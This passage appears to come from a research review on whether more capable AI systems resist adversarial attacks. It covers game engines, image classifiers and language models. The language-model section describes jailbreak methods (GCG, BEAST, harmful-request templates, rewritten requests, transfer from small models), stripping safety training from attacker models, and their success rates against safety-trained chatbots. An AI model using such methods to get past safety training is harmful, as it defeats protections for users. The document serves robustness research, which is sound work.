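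The most direct evidence on whether strength brings consistency comes from Fluri and colleagues' comparison of two versions of Stockfish, one that evaluates positions with a neural network and one that uses an older formula designed by experts. They gave each version enough search to match Leela's strength, which took 81,000 nodes for the network version and 4.1 million for the older one. At this roughly equal strength, the network version's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 after 5.1% of recommended moves, compared with 1.6% for the older version. With only 81,000 nodes, the older version's figure rose to 4.4%, and it did much worse than the network version on rotated boards. Search therefore seems to matter more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation, and equally strong engines can differ greatly in how often their evaluations are inconsistent.

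These checks have two limits as a measure of robustness. They test single positions, but an opponent would have to reach such a position in a real game and then gain from the error. They can also miss errors that an engine makes consistently. For example, a Go program that misjudges rings could misjudge a ring and its mirror image in the same way, and so pass the mirroring test every time.

### Positions that AlphaZero misjudges

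Zahavy and colleagues studied positions that people had composed or collected to confuse engines. Some are variations on a position by the physicist Roger Penrose in which White is far behind on material but can draw by moving only the king, and only to white squares. AlphaZero's network predicted a win in the original position, but its search predicted a loss.

With a million search steps per position, AlphaZero solved 3.64% of a set of 53 fortresses and Penrose positions, and 11.76% of a smaller set of puzzles that require several correct moves. Human players can solve most of these puzzles. The AlphaZero in this experiment had a smaller training run than the full version and was significantly weaker, but it was still a strong player.

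Zahavy and colleagues then let AlphaZero start some of its self-play games from the puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions. It solved 96.23% of the Penrose set and 76.47% of the other puzzles. When it trained on a random part of the Penrose set, it solved 88.24% of the rest. But when it trained on one Penrose position and was tested on another, it solved only 11.76%. KataGo's training on prepared ring positions had the same limit.

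The same work tested whether a team of different players would have fewer blind spots than one player. A single network played as ten players, with an extra input selecting the player. Nine of them received rewards for winning and for placing their pieces differently from their teammates, and the tenth trained only to win. The whole team used the same number of training games as one AlphaZero.

Together the players solved more puzzles than AlphaZero, including two notoriously difficult Penrose positions, if a puzzle counts as solved when any player solves it. In practice, somebody has to choose an answer without knowing which is right. With full training, 100 million search steps and a practical rule for choosing among the answers, the group solved 9.16% more of one large puzzle collection than the player trained only to win. On the Penrose set, the group did no better than that player when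 it used this rule.

In matches, the team was 50 rating points stronger than AlphaZero when the player for each opening was chosen using results from other games. The player trained only to win was 30 points stronger than AlphaZero on its own. Diversity therefore improved capability, and it also helped with some known blind spots. Nobody trained an attacker against the team, so these results don't show whether diversity also makes an engine harder to exploit. More elaborate ways of choosing training opponents gave no substantial gain over simple self-play. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that chess may have too few loops, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, for these methods to help.

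### The missing attack on top chess engines

No published adversarial policy is known to beat Stockfish or Leela from the normal starting position. The closest attempt is by Timbers and colleagues, whose attacker beat an early version of AlphaZero at chess but none of the later ones. Chess engines may be harder to exploit, or nobody may have tried hard enough.

One possible reason is that chess engines search more exactly. Stockfish examines an enormous number of continuations, including unlikely ones, whereas AlphaZero, Leela and KataGo concentrate on moves their networks favour. *Chess AI* (2021) compared Stockfish and Leela on Plaskett's Puzzle, a composed problem with a surprising solution. Stockfish found the solution after searching nearly 1.9 billion positions, while Leela searched the wrong lines deeply. An adversary that relies on a hidden sequence of forcing moves should therefore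 have little success against Stockfish. But exact search helps less against slow plans, as shown by the fortress game, in which Stockfish searched 11 billion positions. The explanation also fits Leela less well, because Leela uses the same general kind of search as KataGo.

Frequent draws may also protect chess engines. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) reports that when AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 2017, it won 28 of 100 games and drew the other 72. A chess player can make a mistake and still draw, whereas a Go program that loses a large group has usually lost the game under the scoring used in the KataGo experiments. If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, as most experts believe, an opponent who only ever draws does no better than is possible against a perfect player, and so doesn't show that the engine is exploitable. Draws can't be the whole explanation,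 though, because a poor player who reliably drew against Stockfish would be nearly as surprising as the Go adversary, and there is no known published example of that either.

Lack of effort is the hardest explanation to rule out. The chess attacker had no wins to learn from against the later versions of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues overcame this problem in Go by training their attacker against a series of increasingly strong victims, but no one is known to have tried this in chess. Exact search and draws probably make a chess attack harder to find, but until someone tries, the evidence shows only that unaided people can no longer exploit the best engines. Leela would be the more informative target because it closely resembles KataGo.

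### How much strong poker programs could lose

Poker players hide their cards, so a player who always acts the same way with the same hand gives information away. The natural goal for a program is a Nash equilibrium. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) measured how close leading programs came to an equilibrium in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

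The game has more than 10^160 decision points, too many to solve directly, so the programs used a simplified version that treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes. They approximated an equilibrium of this smaller game and translated the result back into the full one. An opponent can profit wherever the simplification leaves out something important.

Lisý and Bowling exploit this with a method they call local best response, which needs no training. It asks the program how likely it would be to make each bet with each possible hand, and uses the bets it has actually made to work out which hands it probably holds. It then chooses its own action as if nobody would bet again afterwards. When there is no earlier bet to match, the expected gain from betting an amount a is

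gain = F × P + (1 − F) × [W × (P + a) − (1 − W) × a]

where P is the money already in the pot, F is the chance that the program folds (gives up the hand), and W is the chance of winning if it doesn't fold. Suppose the pot is 10, the bet is 10, the program folds 40% of the time, and the method wins 45% of the remaining hands. The expected gain is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.45 × 20 − 0.55 × 10) = 6.1. If the method would win 55% of all hands without betting, checking would gain only 5.5, so it bets.

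The results are in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand. A player who immediately folds every hand loses 750 on this scale.

| Program | Largest loss found per hand |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 |

All four would have lost less than a quarter as much against this opponent by folding every hand. The worst case is at least this bad, because local best response is not the best possible opponent. Yet in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the top three programs differed by less than 24 on the same scale. Slumbot finished second and Act1 third, although Act1 was less exploitable. Lisý and Bowling did not test the winner, but they expected it to be highly exploitable because its developers had simplified its strategy to save disk space.

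Results against another program, which distinguished all hands but considered only a few bet sizes, show that a failed attack can be misleading. Local best response lost 536 per hand when limited to the same bet sizes. A full best response using those sizes won 90 per hand, so the program was exploitable even though the simpler method had failed. When local best response could choose from 56 bet sizes, it won 2,403 per hand.

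An opponent at the table couldn't have looked up what these programs would do with every hand. The programs were leading competitors, but there was no evidence that they were superhuman, so the results are out of date as evidence about the strongest poker programs. In 2017 Libratus outplayed champion players, partly by using large bets that top players didn't use at the time, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes. The developers of DeepStack, another program from that time, tried local best response against it and reported that the method lost. DeepStack recalculates its strategy as a hand develops, which avoids much of the damage from a fixed simplification. But a loss for local best response doesn't rule out a successful attack, as the program that faced 56 possible bets shows.

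Programs have been more robust in limit hold'em, where the size of each bet is fixed. The game has about 10^14 decision points, few enough for researchers to compute a program's exploitability directly. Lisý and Bowling credit much of the progress in limit hold'em to this ability. In 2015 Cepheus essentially solved the game, after more than 900 processor-years of computation. Cepheus is robust because its developers sought an equilibrium of the game people actually play, whereas the no-limit programs came close to an equilibrium of a different game.

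### Video games, Diplomacy and Stratego

OpenAI Five learned the team video game Dota 2 mainly by self-play and beat the reigning world champions, OG, in April 2019. OpenAI then let the public play against it for several days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, losing 42, but some teams beat it more than once. Because this win rate averages over everyone who played, it is weak evidence of how the program would do against a team that had found a weakness and kept using it.

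DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, in a league of players to keep it from cycling through the same strategies, as programs can in self-play. The main players trained to become good at the whole game, while others, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in them. The main players then had to learn to withstand what the exploiters had found. This is close to the varied, early training against attackers that the Go defences lacked. But AlphaStar reached only the level of the top 0.2% of ranked players, so it doesn't show whether the method would make a superhuman program robust.

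Diplomacy provides a direct test because the same people attacked successively better programs. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) used a version of the seven-player board game without negotiation. The two top finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention each tried to exploit the programs by playing against six copies of one at a time. With seven players, an average score is 14.3%. The experts scored 39.1% against an earlier program, 22.5against one with better training, and 5.7% once that program also used search. They played only 35 games against each program, and the best program was at human level, not above it. Still, both improvements made the program harder to exploit, and adding search reduced the experts' score by a larger proportion than better training did.

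Stratego has hidden pieces and about 10^535 possible game states, which makes existing search methods impractical. DeepNash, described in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), instead learns an approximate equilibrium through self-play, without search. During training, it is penalised for moving too far from a reference strategy, which discourages it from cycling between strategies. The resulting strategy becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), DeepNash reached third place among players on the Gravon games platform and won nearly every match against other Stratego programs. These results against ordinary opponents don't show how close its strategy is to an equilibrium. Match results can be a poor guide to that, as they were for the Leduc poker program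 that Timbers and colleagues tested.

Plain self-play also still produces very strong players. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) spent seven days on four GPUs training a program to play a strategy game with hidden information. It ranked first every week during two months on the public ladder, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. People had many chances to look for weaknesses on the ladder, but an adversary trained on millions of games would be a stronger test. Training one should take little compute, because the simulator that Straka and colleagues released runs more than 40 million frames a second on one GPU.

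### Where people have looked for exploits

The table compares the games by how hard anyone is known to have looked for exploits.

| Game and program | Training method | Strength against people | Known search for exploits | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go: KataGo | Self-play | Superhuman | Trained adversaries, then people | Repeated wins by weak players |
| Chess: Leela, AlphaZero | Self-play | Superhuman | Puzzles, consistency checks, one attempt at a trained attacker | Misjudged positions; no wins against late versions |
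| Chess: Stockfish | Designed search, with a formula or network for evaluation | Superhuman | Puzzles and consistency checks | Misjudged positions, including a missed win |
| No-limit poker: 2013–2016 programs | Equilibrium of a simplified game | Not shown to be superhuman | Local best response | Losses worse than folding every hand |
| Limit poker: Cepheus | Equilibrium of the full game | Essentially perfect | Direct calculation | Almost nothing left to exploit |
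| Dota 2: OpenAI Five | Mainly self-play | Beat the world champions | Open public matches | Some repeated wins by people |
| StarCraft II: AlphaStar | League with exploiters | Top 0.2% of ranked players | Exploiters during training | Weaknesses that it then trained against |
| Diplomacy: SearchBot | Imitation of people, plus search | Human level | Two experts | Less exploitable than earlier programs |
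| Stratego: DeepNash | Self-play aimed at equilibrium | Expert level | None known beyond ordinary matches | Unknown |
| Generals.io program | Self-play | Superhuman | Public ladder only | No reliable exploit reported |

Only for Cepheus is there strong evidence that no large exploit exists, and that evidence comes from calculation, not from a long record of wins. For the Stratego and Generals.io programs, the lack of a known exploit is weak evidence of robustness because there is no known attack comparable to the one on KataGo. The evidence for chess engines is somewhere in between. Decades of human effort and several kinds of automated test have found errors but no reliable way to win, which is better evidence of robustness than there was for KataGo before anyone trained an adversary against it.

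## What larger image classifiers gain

Image recognition has the longest record on this question. Researchers have attacked classifiers of many sizes since 2013, and most now use the same strong test. A lack of effort by attackers therefore explains much less here than in chess.

### The standard test

The usual test set is CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255. The attacker has full access to the network and may move every value up or down by as much as 8, about 3% of the range, which is normally too little to matter to a person.

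RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures robust accuracy (the share of images still classified correctly under attack) with AutoAttack, the combination of four attacks described earlier. AutoAttack searches for harmful changes to the images separately for each network, but it uses the same procedure against every defence. A defence that blocks this procedure can appear more robust than it is, so *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, also invites adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence.

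The MeanSparse defence shows why tests need attacks adapted to the defence. It damps small variations inside a network that has already had adversarial training. Adding it to the best network on the list raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack adapted to MeanSparse then reduced the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the starting point.

Ordinary training gives no protection in this test. One network on the leaderboard, trained only for accuracy, labels 94.78% of ordinary photographs correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones. A network of the same design, adversarially trained with 20 million synthetic images, scores 92.44% on ordinary photographs and 67.31% on attacked ones.

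### Why robustness takes a larger network

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form. For each training image, the method works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of the image.
2. Use the gradient to find which direction of change raises the network's error, and move every pixel value a small step that way.
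3. Move any value that has left the allowed range back to its edge, and repeat from step 2. For CIFAR-10 they used seven rounds.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce its error on the altered image.

They argued that this task needs a larger network than ordinary classification. An ordinary classifier only has to draw a boundary between the training images of different classes, but a robust one also has to keep that boundary out of a small box around every image. A simple boundary that passes between the images may cut through many of the boxes.

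Mądry and colleagues supported the argument with experiments on images of digits, starting with a very small network and repeatedly doubling its size. Small networks could become accurate with ordinary training, but with adversarial training they learned nothing useful and gave the same answer for every image. Larger networks had a lower error under attack. Bubeck and Sellke later compared these experiments with their universal law.

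Mądry and colleagues also reported that size alone helped networks resist one-step attacks, even when they trained only on ordinary images. This is the closest the early work came to showing that capability brings robustness, but one-step attacks follow the gradient only once and are much weaker than attacks that follow it repeatedly. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reported that widening a network helped it resist gradient-based attacks, but not a stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner.

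On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on ordinary images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. It still scored about 86% when the attack images came from a copy of the network trained only on ordinary images. Testing it only on those attack images would have hidden almost all of its weakness. The digit network's accuracy also fell sharply when the changes to the images were only a little larger than those it had trained on.

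### Record scores since 2018

The table compares the ordinary network with several record holders on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list.

| Year | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | Adversarial | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Adversarial, with extra photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Adversarial, with extra photographs and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
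| 2023 | Adversarial, with 50 million synthetic images | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Adversarial, with 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Size, data and training methods all changed over this period, but some entries allow a fairer comparison of network sizes. One group trained three networks with the same method and the same number of synthetic images, 100 million. Robust accuracy was 58.50% for the smallest, 63.38% for a network with 36 million parameters, and 66.10% for one with about 266 million. Adding data could help more than enlarging the network did. A year earlier, a team that included two of the same researchers trained the largest of these designs with and without extra photographs, and robust accuracy was 65.87% with them and 57.14% without.

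Scale therefore increases the effect of adversarial training but does not replace it. A sevenfold increase in size added 2.7 points to a network that already had adversarial training, whereas the ordinary network scored zero. But the leaderboard has only one ordinary network, with 36 million parameters, so a far larger one might do better. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that the benefit of using more computation on each answer also depends on how the model was trained.

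In April 2026 the best CIFAR-10 result was still the 73.71% from 2024, and the list had no entries from 2025 or 2026. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the best robust accuracy was 42.66%, from a 2023 entry on RobustBench. Progress may have become harder, or researchers may have moved on to other problems.

Scale looks more helpful on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes. Attackers there may usually change each colour value by only 4. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) adversarially trained a billion-parameter model on a billion images and reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The 30 ImageNet models that Bunzel (2026) examined in *VanillaBench* average 46.69%. The billion-parameter result shows how much scale can add to adversarial training, but it doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of data.

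### Ordinary accuracy under adversarial training

In the table, ordinary and robust accuracy rise together after 2018 among adversarially trained networks. But these networks are all less accurate on ordinary images than the ordinarily trained one, so accuracy and robustness are negatively related when the two kinds of training are compared.

Bunzel compared the accuracy of 186 robust models with that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10, with the attack limit used above, the robust models scored 7.59 points lower on average. On ImageNet, they scored 8.52 points lower. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because no published figure existed for the exact one. When Bunzel kept only exact matches, the CIFAR-10 loss was 7.92 points.

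Robust models still lose some accuracy on ordinary images, though less than they used to. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% on ordinary images, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.50%. These figures don't show whether better training would close the gap or whether robustness and accuracy unavoidably conflict, as they do in the task Tsipras and colleagues invented.

### How far more computation can go

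Two studies tried to predict the return on further computation. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the size, the loss function, the number of attack steps and the use of a million synthetic images. They took the best result at each level of training computation and fitted

robust accuracy = 50.86 × C^0.01

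where C is the amount of computation. Ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.02, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 70% would take about 5 million times as much. The exponent is rounded to a single digit, so that last figure could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

Other researchers had already passed 70% by then with far less computation, partly by using 50 million synthetic images. The formula therefore describes how much extra computation helps only within a limited set of training methods. Debenedetti and colleagues found that size mattered more once they added synthetic data, and recommended further work on extra data. Their best network reached only 60.14%. When they copied another group's published setup, they got 59.92% instead of the reported 63.58%, so small details of training can matter more than a tenfold increase in computation.

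Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, included the amount and quality of data in their formula. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality. For perfectly realistic images, their formula is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The loss combines errors on ordinary and attacked images. Making the network larger shrinks the first term, and adding data shrinks the second. E remains however large both become. Less realistic images increase B and E, so poor data both slows progress and lowers the ceiling.

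According to this formula, the best use of ten times as much computation is to make the network about 3 times larger and use about 3.3 times as many images. Earlier record holders were too large for the amount of data they used. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters, using the same amount of computation as an earlier network with 267 million. The smaller network was more robust, at 71.59% compared with 70.69%. With more computation, they reached 73.71%, which is still the highest result on the list.

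The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. They estimate that humans score about 90% too, and that matching this would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. Their best network took just over 10^21. An extrapolation across almost nine orders of magnitude can't give a reliable figure, and a better training method would change it. But the estimate does suggest that enlarging the networks of 2024 is not a practical way to reach 90%.

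### Why the ceiling is below 100%

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some attacked photographs no longer showed the object in their label. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, labelled the 2,629 attacked photographs that had fooled the best network. The three people got about 64% of them right on average. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on all 10,000 would be 90.46%.

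They classed 727 of the photographs as invalid, meaning that at most one of the four labellers gave the original label and no one gave it with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid photographs, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. For example, the attack had changed a horse into something that people also took for another animal. The limit of 8 was meant to prevent such changes. Without the invalid photographs, the network scores 79.49% and people an estimated 96.46%.

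Part of the remaining gap therefore comes from the test, but people still outscore the network by about 17 points. Only three people took part, so the human score may match the predicted ceiling partly by luck. The 90% figure also doesn't measure how robust people are, because the attacks targeted the network. An attacker who could optimise images against a particular person might fool them much more often.

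### Robustness to corruption is not robustness to attack

A more recent study seems to show that size helps a great deal without adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models on ImageNet and fitted

attack success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(parameters)

so that each tenfold increase in size lowers the rate by about 13 points. The formula gives 34% for a model with 100 million parameters and 21% for one with a billion. Larger models had usually trained on more data as well. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, a tenfold increase in size was worth 12.5 points and a tenfold increase in data only 0.5.

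The attack success rate in this formula is an average over six kinds of altered image:

- random changes in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- geometric masks laid over the picture, in two versions
- manipulated objects from another image collection
- common corruptions of the kind that noise, blur or bad weather cause
- drawings and other artistic versions of the objects.

None of these involves searching for the change that most harms the model being tested. The average measures how well a model handles unusual pictures, which is closer to capability as defined here than to adversarial robustness. Szegedy and colleagues had found the same difference between random noise and deliberately chosen changes. A larger model may recognise more photographs that are foggy or partly covered and still have a robust accuracy of zero. Zimmerli and colleagues say future work should test whether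 their trends hold for gradient-based attacks.

Even for these milder changes, targeted training could make up for a smaller size. Zimmerli and colleagues retrained ResNet50, which has 25.6 million parameters, on pictures covered by masks. It then came close to human accuracy in a test with ten easily distinguished classes. Two ordinary models with three and six times as many parameters did much worse once the masks became more opaque. The retrained ResNet50 also handled masks of new shapes, sizes and angles, but not masks in new colours.

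## Language models: the size of the target and the skill of the attacker

For image classifiers, size mainly increased the benefit of adversarial training. Language models allow a cleaner test of the effect of size, because some developers release families of models that differ in size and little else. One language model can also attack another, so researchers can vary the attacker's skill as well as the target's.

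Early findings were mixed on whether larger models are more robust. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues in which larger models were somewhat harder to break, though it compared only three sizes. It also cites work from 2022 and 2023 on inverse scaling, where some problems get worse as models grow. A 2024 attack, which fills a model's input with many examples of bad behaviour, often worked better on larger models that could take in more text. It is unclear whether those models were more susceptible or had room for more examples.

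### Two families of models, seven tasks

Howe and colleagues studied two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Pythia has ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). This makes it well suited to studying the effect of size, although it performs much worse than newer models. Qwen2.5 is more capable, and they tested versions with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

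Six of the tasks have only two possible answers, which leaves no doubt about whether an attack has succeeded:

- whether an email is spam
- whether a film review is positive
- in which of two conversations a chatbot is more helpful
- in which of two conversations it is more harmless
- whether two passwords match
- which of two words is longer.

They trained each model on 20,000 examples of a task before attacking it. In the seventh task, the chat versions of Qwen2.5 received harmful requests, and another language model judged whether they had complied. For every task, the attack success rate covers only inputs that the model handled correctly before the attack, because otherwise a weak model's ordinary mistakes would count as successful attacks.

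All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the input. The first tries random strings until one works. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses the model's gradient to find promising replacements for single tokens, tests them, keeps the best and repeats. The third, BEAST, builds its string one token at a time and needs only the model's outputs.

### Size without adversarial training

Larger Pythia models were often more robust to GCG, but not on every task.

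| Task | Accuracy before attack, smallest and largest Pythia | Effect of size on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 86.1% and 95.5% | Attack success falls from almost 100% to under 20% |
| Spam | 98.0% and 99.0% | Attack success is higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million |
| Word length | 87.6% and 96.0% | No visible gain |

The accuracy figures help separate size from capability. All the models were already good at detecting spam, so the larger ones had little room to improve on that task. The word-length result is stronger evidence against the view that capability brings robustness, because accuracy rose by more than eight points but robustness did not improve.

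Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on the film review and harmlessness tasks, no more robust on spam, and not clearly more robust on helpfulness. The differences between sizes were also smaller than in Pythia, partly because the range of sizes was narrower. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's huge training set, much of it generated by larger models, is another reason.

The chat models provided the clearest evidence that larger models are more robust, since each larger model was harder to make comply with harmful requests. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, arguing that larger models learn more from each adversarial example. The experiment can't confirm that explanation, because all the chat models had received safety training.

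### More computation for the attacker

Against models of every size, attacks became steadily more successful as attackers used more computation. The results roughly follow

p/(1 − p) = B × C^a

where p is the attack success rate, C is the attacker's computation, and B and a are constants that depend on the model, task and attack. The left-hand side is the odds of success. If a were 1, ten times as much computation would multiply the odds by ten. An attack that started with a 1% success rate would reach about 9%, then 50%, then 91% with successive tenfold increases.

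A low success rate can simply mean that the attacker stopped too early. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found that small attack budgets made models look more robust than they were. They studied search-ranking models and reward models, which grade a chatbot's answers during its training. Their token-changing attacks ran for up to 512 rounds and tested 256 candidates in each.

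Comparisons between sizes need a further correction, because each query to a larger model takes more computation, whether or not the model is harder to fool. Howe and colleagues therefore divided the attack computation by the computation used for the target's original training. On this measure, larger models were usually still harder to attack, and *a* was often smaller for them. But size made little difference to *a* in GCG attacks on the password and word-length tasks, and in BEAST attacks on spam detection, *a* was larger for larger models in both families.

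### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on attacks. In each round they attacked 200 training examples and added the results to a pool. They trained each classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary data. They made the attacks stronger over time, because a fixed attack soon stopped working.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training reduced GCG's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Ordinary accuracy usually stayed the same or rose, whereas robust image classifiers generally lose some accuracy. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of Pythia's original training computation had succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the original computation, it succeeded less than 10% of the time.

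Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall because each round took more. They kept any lead they started with but did not widen it. They may therefore have needed fewer rounds largely because they started ahead, which weakens the explanation for the chat models' results.

Size made more difference when the attack changed. Howe and colleagues trained models against adversarial strings at the end of the input, then tested them with the string 90% of the way through. Larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string moved to the very beginning, no model size was reliably protected. A person would recognise the same trick in a different place, just as a person who can counter one cyclic attack in Go can usually counter its variations.

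Training against a weak attack prepared models poorly for a strong one. After training on random strings, small models' failure rate under GCG fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models improved less. Tamber and colleagues report a similar limit in text-scoring models, where training against changed words gave incomplete protection against attacks that insert new text. Combining several kinds of adversarial training made models more robust than single methods did, sometimes even against the attack a single method targeted. It also improved performance on ordinary tasks.

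### When both sides spend more

Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needed for a 2% chance of success on one input, and how this grew with adversarial training. At every model size they studied, doubling the computation spent on adversarial training less than doubled the computation the attacker needed. If each doubling raised the attacker's requirement by 40%, for example, an attacker who also doubled their computation would have more than they needed, so their success rate would rise. Attackers did even better when they used a different attack from the one used in training.

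The curves for larger models were more favourable to the defender. If that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large, adversarially trained model would eventually take more resources than defending it.

That forecast extends a trend well beyond 12 billion parameters, on tasks much simpler than a chatbot's. It also counts only the compute the defender uses for adversarial training, not the compute needed to build a larger model. But GCG uses a lot of compute to generate training examples. Howe and colleagues point out that more efficient methods, such as the latent adversarial training proposed for Go, might help defenders keep up with attackers even without larger models.

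### Why newer studies give different answers

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreaks on the chat versions of Qwen2.5. It compared GCG with an attack that needs much less computation, which puts a harmful request into one of several ready-made templates. The table shows the success rate within ten steps and the average computation, in trillions of operations, needed to succeed on half the requests.

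| Parameters | GCG: success rate | GCG: computation | Templates: success rate | Templates: computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 81% | 173.7 | 98% | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 73% | 399.7 | 94% | 22.8 |

Success per unit of computation fell 19.7-fold for GCG between the smallest and largest model, but only 2.6-fold for templates. Much of the fall for GCG comes from the larger model's size. Each GCG step tests 128 candidate strings on the target, so the computation per step grows almost in proportion to the target's size, and the largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest. An attacker would have needed far more computation per success even if the larger model had been just as easy to fool.

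The success rates avoid this problem because they are based on steps, not computation. The larger model resisted GCG better, cutting its success rate by 26 percentage points, but it cut the success rate of templates, which need less computation, by only 5. Success also stayed at 97% or more at all three sizes when another language model repeatedly rewrote the request. An attacker would naturally choose an attack that size does little to stop.

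Attackers can also avoid the cost of querying a large model by developing their attack on a small one. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised strings against the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, then tried them on Qwen3-8B, a newer model about 16 times its size. The strings worked on 15% of requests within ten steps.

The kind of training a model received after pretraining (its initial training on large amounts of text) affected the attacks' success more than the model's size did. Tulu 3 is a model with 8 billion parameters whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. After pretraining alone, all three attacks succeeded on every request. After training on examples of good answers, the success rates fell to 31% for GCG, 42% for rewritten requests and 50% for templates. They rose to 54%, 79% and 90% in the final version, which was also trained on preferences between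 answers and on tasks with checkable results.

Safety training can also protect against one attack and not another. A version of Qwen3-4B with additional safety training complied with 75% of rewritten requests, down from 98%, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used natural-language attacks and left the model unprepared for strings of odd tokens. Someone comparing released models of different sizes could easily mistake effects like these for effects of size.

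A more favourable result for size comes from Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*. They study in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its input. Their theorem concerns a highly simplified model with one layer, which learns to predict a number from d other numbers. An adversary may shift the distribution of tasks by a distance of up to ρ. In simplified form, they prove that

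worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a small remainder

where m measures the width of the model's attention mechanism, N is the number of examples in the input, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. A larger m reduces the first penalty. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the shift a model can safely tolerate grows with √m, so a model four times as wide tolerates a shift twice as large. In simulations with widths from 4 to 1,024, the exponent was 0.453, close to the predicted 0.5.

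However, the formula doesn't support unlimited gains from size. The second penalty does not contain m, so for a fixed number of examples it eventually limits how large a shift the theorem can guarantee is safe. The theorem's adversary changes the overall mix of tasks, while GCG searches for one input that a particular model gets wrong, so a model could withstand the first and still fail against the second. Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 real language models with up to 7 billion parameters, but describe the results only as "qualitative evidence". Only models capable of in-context learning showed any robustness of this kind.

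### Language models attacking one another

The studies so far vary the target but keep the attacker's method fixed. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) also varied the attacker's capability. They tested more than 600 pairs of language models, with one model in each pair writing jailbreaks against the other.

Panfilov and colleagues measured capability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics. The 22 attackers were open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. These models normally refuse to help with jailbreaks, so the researchers first removed their safety training. This changed the attackers' exam scores by at most 4 points, and the strongest attacker scored 62%. The 29 targets kept their safety training and included commercial models from Google,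 OpenAI and Anthropic.

The attackers used four published methods that all rely on persuasive or misleading prompts in ordinary language. Each attacker had about 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. For each pair of attacker and target, Panfilov and colleagues took the success rate of the best method.

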